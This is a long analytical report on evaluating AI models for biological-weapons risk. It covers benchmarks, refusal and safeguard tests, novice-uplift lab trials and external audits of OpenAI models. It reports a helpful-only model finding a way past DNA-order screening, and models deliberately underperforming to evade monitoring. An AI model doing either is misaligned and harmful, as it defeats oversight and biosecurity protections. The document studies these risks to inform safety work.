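| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 (about 16% each) |

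Every model that beat GPT-5.5 had refused a sizeable share of the questions. Claude Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the pathogen test, so its lead there is almost no evidence of which model knows more. The World Class Bio results are more reliable. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, and even if it had failed all the others, its total would be about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. Readers can calculate this only if the evaluator publishes the refusal rate as well as the score.

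### Agentic tests

In an agentic test, the model gets software tools and a job with several steps, and has to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tasks, each corresponding to a step on a possible route to obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. The first measures whether a model can design pieces of DNA that fit together. The second measures whether it could get a sequence past DNA suppliers' checks. The third requires it to write code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure. A program checks the results against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, so scoring needs no human judgment.

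For the baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, could not use AI, and together spent 175 hours on the tests. They averaged 33% on the DNA design test, 22% on the supplier checks and 20% on the robot test.

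All eight models beat the median expert on every task for which they had a usable score. On the DNA design task, they scored between 70% and 100%, but the three Claude models with the lowest score, a score just above it and the highest score had each refused over half of the attempts. On the robot task, scores ranged from 51% to 100%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scoring 100%. The supplier-check task was the hardest, with scores of 39% to 78%, and Liu and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the lack of any published method to follow. Only four models answered it often enough to be scored. Three others refused every time, although the prompt did not reveal its purpose, and a fourth refused more than nine times in ten.

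The comparison with experts flatters the models. Every task was a programming problem, and some of the biologists lost marks through coding errors. For two of the tasks they would normally have used specialised design software or worked by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a better baseline would let people use their usual tools. Their results are good evidence that models can do this work at a computer, but weaker evidence that they do it better than a biologist would in an ordinary working day. (They also tried one model's robot code in a real laboratory, which the next section discusses.)

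Requiring code can also change how models rank. According to *Same Biology, Different Scores*, models that do well on a version of a task without code can drop almost to the bottom when they have to run programs. Some models also refuse a question when they have tools but answer it when they don't. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the coding problem on ABC-Bench, where its biological reasoning was strong but it sometimes submitted programs with simple formatting mistakes. A low agentic score may therefore reflect weak software skills, which the next version of a model could improve without learning any more biology.

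*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests whether a language model can operate biological AI models. One of its nine tasks is to plan a protein-design project. In the other eight, the model carries out parts of such a project, such as finding the right data, choosing a suitable design tool, running it and picking the best results. A second AI model marks the plan against a rubric, and evaluators compare the other answers with reference solutions or known data. Only three of the nine tasks have an expert baseline.

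When SecureBio ran ABLE on GPT-5.5, the model refused so often that few clean results remained, though on those it performed on par with other leading models. In the planning task, it declined in every run, then offered to help with a safer alternative, researched it, and produced a plan that met many of the original criteria. A corrected score excludes these runs and a count of refusals treats them as safe, so neither measure shows that the model did part of the work.

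### Open-ended probing by experts

Fixed tests cover only what their writers thought of, so evaluators also let specialists talk to a model freely. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours testing GPT-5.5 this way, to find out how readily it would answer dangerous questions and how extensive its knowledge was.

The experts had no mark scheme or human baseline. They compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor and with their own knowledge, which can be a demanding standard. One expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. The proposal largely matched a real study that had not yet been published, so the model could not have read about it. Another time, the model misinterpreted a published paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out.

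The experts concluded that the model tended to explain concepts but omit practical detail, which probably limits its value for novices more than for experienced scientists. They also noticed that its safer replies sometimes contained information that someone could misuse. An automated grader might have recorded those replies as refusals.

Nobody can repeat probing exactly, because the result depends on who the experts are, what they think to try and how much time they have. Even comparing the model with the earlier one was difficult, because the two had different safeguards. Probing is best at finding problems that a fixed test can then measure.

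### Safeguard tests

A test of safeguards has to count a model's needless refusals as well as its failures to refuse when it should, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) counts both, using 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each prompt was included only after three rounds of expert review ended in agreement.

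The prompts fall into three groups. The first has 249 prompts about the most dangerous knowledge, which the designers think a model should withhold from everyone except vetted people who test safeguards. Another 149 concern legitimate research that could be misused, which a model should withhold from the general public but could give to approved scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. Many of these are deliberately borderline, such as basic questions about a risky subject. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the aim as a "Goldilocks balance", in which a model refuses neither too much nor too little.

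Each model receives every prompt ten times, as a single message without tools. If the developer's filter blocks the reply, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise three small AI models decide by majority vote whether the reply contains the substance of what the user asked for. A full answer with a warning counts as an answer, while general background in place of the requested information counts as a refusal. All three of these small models agreed about 96% of the time. BioTIER's standard is the experts' shared opinion of what a model should refuse, so it has no human baseline in the usual sense.

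Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. On the 398 prompts that a model should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. GPT-5 refused 73%, and the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, refused 47%. Nearly all the models did well on the 144 harmless prompts, and most answered over 98% of them. The main exceptions were the most cautious models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only 76%. It wrongly answered about 14 of the dangerous prompts and wrongly refused about 34 of the harmless ones.

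Most of those needless refusals concerned subjects near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so the model was misjudging that boundary more than it was avoiding biology. There is also some evidence that a developer can improve one score without harming the other. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the original run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous prompts to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones had barely changed. Almost all its refusals now came from a filter around the model, whereas none had in the original run. The share of dangerous prompts refused fell from 67% to 52% for GPT-5.5 and from 80% to 68% for Grok 4.20, and stayed at 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

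These changes make rankings hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a new model, Beam, refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and ranked second of 13. The same score would have ranked far below second among the 52 models in the original study.

The breakdown by subject may be more useful to a developer than the total, because an auditor who finds a gap in one subject can tell the developer what to fix. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for over 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four best models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject.

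BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone. It does not cover attempts to defeat the safeguards, long conversations or languages other than English. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of a model's refusal policy. AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development but had no part in the method or the analysis.

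*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents BioSecBench-Refusal, a related test for agents. According to Marshall and colleagues, it mixes 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard. An agent has to notice the hazards without refusing the routine tasks. This is closer to how a scientist would use a model, since a dangerous step may only become apparent halfway through a project.

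### Testing biological AI models

Few of these methods work for biological AI models. Such a model usually cannot hold a conversation, so an evaluator cannot ask it for advice or test whether it refuses. It takes in a genetic or protein sequence and produces another sequence or a number, which the evaluator compares with laboratory measurements. An expert baseline would make little sense because nobody makes these predictions by reading a genome, so the natural comparison is with other models.

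As a safeguard, developers of open biological models have relied on leaving data about dangerous pathogens out of training, expecting that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. BioRiskEval, a framework by the AI data company Scale with Princeton University, SecureBio and others, tests that expectation. It measures how well a model represents viral genomes and how well it predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of a virus. The researchers applied it to Evo 2, an open-weight model with filtered training data, and found that the excluded knowledge may persist.

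The model's abilities were modest. Its predictions of the effects of mutations had a correlation of about 0.2 with the measured results, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. Scale considers that far too unreliable for a weapon. A developer's statement that it removed dangerous data describes what went into the model, so an auditor still has to test what the model can do. With an open-weight model, that includes what it could do after someone else has altered it.

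### Leaks, holdout sets and saturation

If a model has already seen a test's answers, it may recall ones it could not have worked out, and its score will then overstate its ability. This can happen because language models learn from enormous amounts of online text, which can include published benchmarks. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the test or on very similar material.

The simplest way to protect a test is to keep it secret. World Class Bio and the tests on molecular biology and human pathogens are non-public, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. Developers and researchers can ask for access to BioTIER, and Liu and colleagues left the prompt for their most sensitive task out of their paper. B3's designers point out that nobody can train a model on a test's answers if the test has none. Secrecy also limits the information hazard, but it prevents outsiders from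 checking whether the questions are any good, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

Complete secrecy is often impractical because developers need to use a test to improve their models. As a compromise, designers can write more questions than they need, release some, and keep the rest private as a holdout set. If a model gets 80% on the released questions and 60% on the private ones, when earlier models did equally well on both, it was most likely trained on the released questions. BioTIER has a holdout set to detect this. The method works only if the two sets are equally difficult, and each use of the private set on a developer's own system risks exposing it.

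Even without a leak, a benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. The robot task in ABC-Bench, with two perfect scores, and BioTIER's harmless prompts are almost saturated. The VCT is not, since even GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is well below the maximum. But the VCT's comparison with experts can already no longer show improvement at the top, because once a model has beaten every expert in the sample, the percentile stays at 100 however much the score rises.

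A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it can't measure further progress among the best ones. SecureBio watches for saturation on its public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, all run with identical settings. It also combines the results into a single Bio Capabilities Index. Such an index can keep rising after some of its components have stopped, if someone keeps adding harder tests. The harder tests are increasingly agentic, and these take longer to build and are harder to find experts for. ABC-Bench's robot task, for example, had nine people in its baseline.

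## What a test score says about the risk of an attack

A model that outscores virologists on a virology test makes an attack more likely only if several other conditions hold. The score has to reflect a real ability, and someone who wants to do harm has to be able to get the model to use it. They then have to turn the model's answers into successful laboratory work at a stage where they would otherwise have failed, and they have to manage every other stage of the attack. Researchers have studied some of these steps with human subjects, but for the rest they have little more than arguments.

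### From the score to the model's ability

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reported that in mid-2025 benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They doubted that all of these benchmarks measured something an attacker would need. One part of LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, takes published laboratory procedures, inserts errors and asks the model to find them. An attacker could read the published version instead, so a high score on that part is weak evidence of danger. Other questions reminded them of a science quiz.

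Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because its questions are very hard and cover practical troubleshooting. They were still sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this kind, since the questions leave out most of what goes wrong in real work. They argued that a model that does badly on such a test probably adds little risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous.

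### From the model's ability to its user's

A benchmark usually measures a model working alone, on questions that experts have phrased well. A novice may use the model less skillfully, but can also spend days on a problem and check one model's answer against another's.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how well people and AI models together did biology tasks at a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench,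 and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the benchmarks using only the internet, and the novices with models scored higher on three. That comparison probably favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people supplied all the results on the written tests, which is a small sample for generalising about novices.

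The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not using the models as effectively as they could, so a model's own score can overstate what a beginner will achieve with it. The gap may well shrink as people gain practice. Safeguards did not seem to hold the novices back, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that someone could misuse.

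A fourfold gain is large, but a model could do these tasks by itself. A participant who pasted in the question and copied out the reply would often have scored well, whereas laboratory work requires someone to carry out the physical steps.

### From advice to laboratory work

The first controlled studies covered only planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and that neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

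In 2024, Anthropic also ran a small laboratory experiment in which some participants carried out basic biology procedures with Claude and others with only the internet. The experiment found no evidence that Claude helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them could use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes.

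It is unclear how much higher they would have had to score to cause alarm. Anthropic expressed its threshold as a multiple of the internet-only result, which was 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. A plan can also score highly even if no one could carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of hands-on work, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran it between June and August 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76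 access to the internet only.

For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

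Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

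A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, but the result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% without a model to 13.2% with one.

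Other results from the trial slightly favour the models. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with models than without.

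They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore modestly hinder novices or make them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed, though a gain is more likely than a hindrance. A tenfold gain for novices using these models looks very unlikely.

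Such gains cannot simply be multiplied across the stages of an attack. Multiplying gains of 1.4 on each of three tasks would give nearly a threefold gain overall, but the same analysis put the gain for completing all three core tasks at only about 1.3, perhaps because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next.

### Poor hands or poor advice

The trial's results may have been disappointing because novices lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, or because the advice was bad. Better models would help much only if the advice was the problem.

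The DNA task offers some evidence, because part of it is done at a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and pick a suitable way to join them before doing the laboratory work. By the original analysis's count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

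*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, went back to the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four joined the right pieces by the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked in the laboratory. Of these, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% for the original count of 56.

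The 41% may be too high for novices in general. People who noticed or avoided a model's mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench, and nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a correct plan. Still, the analysis suggests that poor lab technique is unlikely to explain the whole result. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift.

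Neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the people using AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

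A robot could make manual skill less important. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a June 2025 experiment in which a language model wrote the code for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly. All three attempts worked, and sequencing confirmed the product. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and live photographs, and passed error messages back to it. Nobody had to change the code once it ran without errors.

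The experiment confirms that a high score on the benchmark's robot task can carry over to a real machine. Three successes in a row do not establish how reliably it does so, because a method that works only 37% of the time would produce such a run about 5% of the time. The experiment also had no comparison group and required a suitable robot, which most novices do not have.

### From laboratory work to an attack

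A participant who succeeded at every task in the trial would still have been far from carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The trial did not test choosing an agent, spreading it or avoiding detection.

These simplifications could make a laboratory trial overstate the danger, because a real attacker might never obtain the equipment. But a trial can also understate it. Ho and Berg note that determined attackers may have more motivation than a trial's participants and far more time than a study allows. An organiser of the trial wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

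Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has some of the skills a novice lacks, and can ask better questions and spot false answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before. A trial with novices would miss this, and GovAI's trial organiser wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now.

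The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. Participants used those available between June and August 2025, several generations behind the models on sale in late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The main evidence on newer models comes from developers. Anthropic says its own assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. WDBO reported that in September 2026 the company said the evidence for its current models was no longer certain, and that it could not repeat an assurance it had given about older ones.

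According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times the same month that models such as Claude still had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. He expected that models built specifically for biological research could change this. Neither he nor Anthropic could point to a published trial in which people used the newest models in a laboratory.

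### The dispute over hands-on skill

Many of these disagreements rest on a dispute about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written methods leave out. If the need for this skill is a high barrier, even perfect instructions from a model will not produce many capable attackers.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the barrier to a biological attack is much lower than most assessments assume, so these assessments create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 through complex chemical syntheses without formal training, and they describe past efforts to write down every step of making a virus. They also questioned three language models from 2024 and judged that the models could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from purchased synthetic DNA.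 They say better tests would help but concede that it may already be too late for these to make a meaningful difference.

Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion. They tested only whether the models' instructions were accurate on paper, and nobody followed those instructions in a laboratory. The explosives case involved chemistry, which doesn't require keeping cells alive, and they chose it because the man succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts with biological weapons are evidence against their conclusion.

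*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio (2026), gives a more detailed version of the argument. They object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing. Manual techniques such as measuring small volumes take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without. Following a procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Only diagnosing failures that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs mainly the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. But most of those people learned from teachers in a working laboratory, and an attacker working in secret would have to learn without a teacher.

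Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, yet over half of the internet-only group succeeded. This is good evidence for Brent and McKelvey's claim about manual skill, but weaker evidence that AI makes the difference, because people who can learn a skill from videos do not need a model to teach them. A low skill barrier raises the risk from everyone, including people who never use a chatbot, and leaves less for a model to add.

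Peppin and colleagues start from the opposite worry, which is that policy has run ahead of the evidence. Reviewing the research at the end of 2024, they found that it was often speculative, that its methods were immature or poorly described, and that one contractor had been involved in most of the studies comparing models with the internet. They found no study connecting better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for research on the whole chain from intention to release. (Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models.)

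Their complaint about missing evidence has held up better than their reassurance, which concerned models that are now about two years old. Small studies that find no significant effect often miss real ones, as the much larger 2025 trial illustrates.

Ho and Berg took a position between these two. They found no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to build biological weapons, but they found enough to make it plausible. They thought this largely justified Anthropic's decision to add precautions. They suspected that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill. They took the need for a well-equipped laboratory more seriously, but noted that quite a lot of people already have access to one.

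A three-group trial could settle much of the argument about skill. One group would have only the internet, another a current model, and the third complete, expert-checked written instructions. If the group with instructions still failed, no model could do much for novices through text alone, and Brent and McKelvey would be wrong about the skill barrier. If that group mostly succeeded and the model group did nearly as well, while the internet group lagged far behind, the sceptics would have to accept that AI removes a real obstacle. If all three groups did well, skill would be a weak barrier and the model would add little.

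Even then, Peppin and colleagues could reply that laboratory work is only one stage. To answer them, researchers would need people, with and without a model, to take a harmless project from an empty room to a finished product, finding their own materials and equipment. Such a study would be slow and expensive. GovAI's trial organiser says that rigorous studies already take too long for commercial release schedules, and suggests running laboratory trials about every six months to check what the faster benchmarks mean. In the organiser's experience, trials are limited more by a shortage of people who can run them than by money.

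### Why a pass says more than a flag

A low test score can help an auditor judge risk even when a high one does not. A model that is dangerous because of what it knows should do well on a test of that knowledge, so a model that does badly probably isn't dangerous. But many models that do well will also be harmless, because an attacker needs more than knowledge.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a model would give an attacker substantial help. A test flags 90% of the models that would, and also 30% of those that would not. Out of 1,000 such models:

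| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not dangerous | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 580 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. Of the 420 that the test flags, 180 are dangerous, so a flag raises that probability to about 43%. A flagged model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous, even though the test catches nine in ten dangerous models.

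The same calculation in odds shows where the asymmetry comes from. The starting odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 4. A pass multiplies them by the chance that a dangerous model passes, divided by the chance that a harmless one does:

0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1/7

A flag multiplies them by the corresponding ratio for flags:

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

A pass therefore cuts the odds sevenfold, while a flag only triples them. To make a flag more convincing, test designers would have to flag fewer harmless models, for example by adding evidence from trials with people.

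Benchmarks increasingly flag nearly every leading model, because nearly every one beats the experts. If a test flagged all the dangerous models and 90% of the others, a flag would raise the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 22%. Such a test could still clear a weak model, but it would provide almost no information about whether a strong one is dangerous.

The example also shows how two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same score. Someone who starts at 50% instead of 20% will be at 75% after a flag, and still at 12.5% after a pass. The starting estimate has to come from a judgement about attackers, materials and skills, because a test result can't provide it. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Peppin and colleagues about that judgement.

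### When a low score cannot clear a model

A pass is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have failed. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable, for example when evaluators use poor prompts, leave out software tools, or allow too few attempts. A more patient attacker may then get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Counting refusals as wrong answers can also make a capable model look incapable.

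A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, in which the company pushed the model to evade monitoring. A low score that depends on the model's cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of low capability than it appears.

Suppose that for either reason the test in the example catches only 50% of dangerous models but still flags 30% of the others. Then 100 dangerous models pass along with 560 harmless ones, and a model that passes has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. The score looks the same, so a reader who still trusts the 90% figure will believe the chance is 3%. This is why the elicitation details missing from developers' reports matter so much.

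A low score can mislead even when the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. The test may measure the wrong ability, such as textbook knowledge when the main danger is the model's skill at operating design tools. It may be designed for the wrong user, since a model that cannot help a beginner may still save an expert months of work. The model may also change after the test, if the developer gives it new tools or someone retrains an open-weight version.

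Running more tests helps only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and each test wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. If two tests each catch 90% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But if half of the dangerous models can hide their ability in any test, and the tests always catch the other half, 100 dangerous models pass both tests. Of the 800 harmless models, 560 pass the first test and 392 pass both. A model that passes both then has a 100 in 492 chance of being dangerous, or about 20%, the same as before testing.

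## How an audit is carried out and what access it needs

An outside tester needs the developer's help to avoid a false pass. The developer decides which version of the model to hand over, what to disclose about it and how long the tester may use it. SecureBio tested a series of OpenAI models in 2026, and the terms of access changed enough between models to show how useful different kinds of access are.

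### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, at most six working days. OpenAI supplied two checkpoints and switched off its biological filters but left the model's trained refusals in place, so the results depended on those refusals as well as on the model's knowledge.

SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks on the newer checkpoint at the highest reasoning setting. It asked each question at least ten times to separate real differences from luck. It also ran its two agentic tests and BioTIER, the safeguard test. The three biologists spent about 22 hours probing the model, using both checkpoints. Their specialities ranged from viruses that attack the nervous system to the evolution of bacteria.

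Apart from the model's high scores on the knowledge tests, the main findings concerned refusals. The model consistently recognised high-risk requests, but it sometimes helped even when it refused. On the task about DNA suppliers' checks, it wholly or partly refused 23% of the time, yet usually submitted a partly correct answer. In a protein-design task, it declined to recommend a tool for a harmful purpose, then named suitable tools while discussing harmless uses. The biologists could also sometimes weaken a refusal in conversation.

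They also noticed that the model admitted uncertainty more readily than older models such as o3, for example by declining to guess paper titles. This could matter for misuse, because novices often cannot spot an invented answer.

SecureBio left several questions open:

- GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but the older model's filters were on and the newer one's were off. The comparison therefore said nothing clear about how the released product would behave.
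- Refusals left gaps in the protein-design results. Two of the three biologists also met so many refusals in their own specialities that they could not establish how much the model knew.
- Nobody made a systematic attempt to break the safeguards, so SecureBio did not know whether a determined attacker could.

SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. This conclusion is not a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

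It is also unclear how closely the results describe the model that OpenAI later sold. The checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Bio in April, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a SecureBio score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5 on the same test. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It could have come from a later version of the model, different software around it or a change in the test.

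### What a helpful-only version added

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI had already supplied several checkpoints for testing, including the one it expected to launch. This time it also provided a helpful-only version of that checkpoint.

The helpful-only version made the most difference on the task about DNA suppliers' checks. The launch version refused the task outright, as did other leading models with their safeguards on, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to do it. The helpful-only version set a new record, and in the large majority of attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

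The biologists could now explore subjects that refusals had blocked in April. They concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help with research that could be misused, although it still needed a person's judgement. OpenAI's summary of their work is more specific about who would benefit, mentioning laboratory scientists with little computing experience.

After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with BioTIER. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless ones, so OpenAI could probably have made the safeguards stricter without blocking much ordinary science.

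It is unclear whether OpenAI acted on this result. SecureBio doesn't mention a reply from OpenAI. The system card summarises SecureBio's findings about the model's abilities but leaves out the 66%, possibly because OpenAI wrote the summary before SecureBio ran the safeguard test. When OpenAI released updated versions of the model in August, it said they had the same set of safeguards as the July versions, though it could have adjusted those safeguards without announcing it.

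SecureBio reported weakened refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI corrected them. A developer can act on a finding more easily before a launch than after it, which is a good reason to test an unreleased model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

### Outside testing in developers' own reports

Many readers learn of an external auditor's findings only from the developer's summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an assessment by SecureBio that was broader than the one in April. SecureBio received an ordinary checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards.

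Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests but not on others. It scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had seen at the time, but its score on World Class Bio was 61.6%, down from 67.6%. On the task about suppliers' checks, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored almost the same, at 0.728 and 0.726. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks on both of that task's criteria, though expert reviewers doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice. The average scores don't show that answer or the reviewers' doubts about it.

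OpenAI lists refusals among the things SecureBio tested, but its summary omits the results for them and how long SecureBio had access to the model. The card includes OpenAI's own tests of its safeguards, but in its summaries for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI reported SecureBio's findings about the model's abilities and left out its findings about the safeguards.

The card also shows that outside work has changed how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI now runs the virology test in the format SecureBio recommends instead of the easier one it used for o3. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, which implies it refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions gives about 60%, within three points of SecureBio's 57.8%. This close agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly.

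Outside evaluators have also had little time with Anthropic's models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government testers have had deeper access to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their filters, along with details of how these worked and where they were known to fail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all at some point let outsiders adjust the settings that control how a model chooses its words.

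### The model, information about it, and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model itself, information about it, and time.

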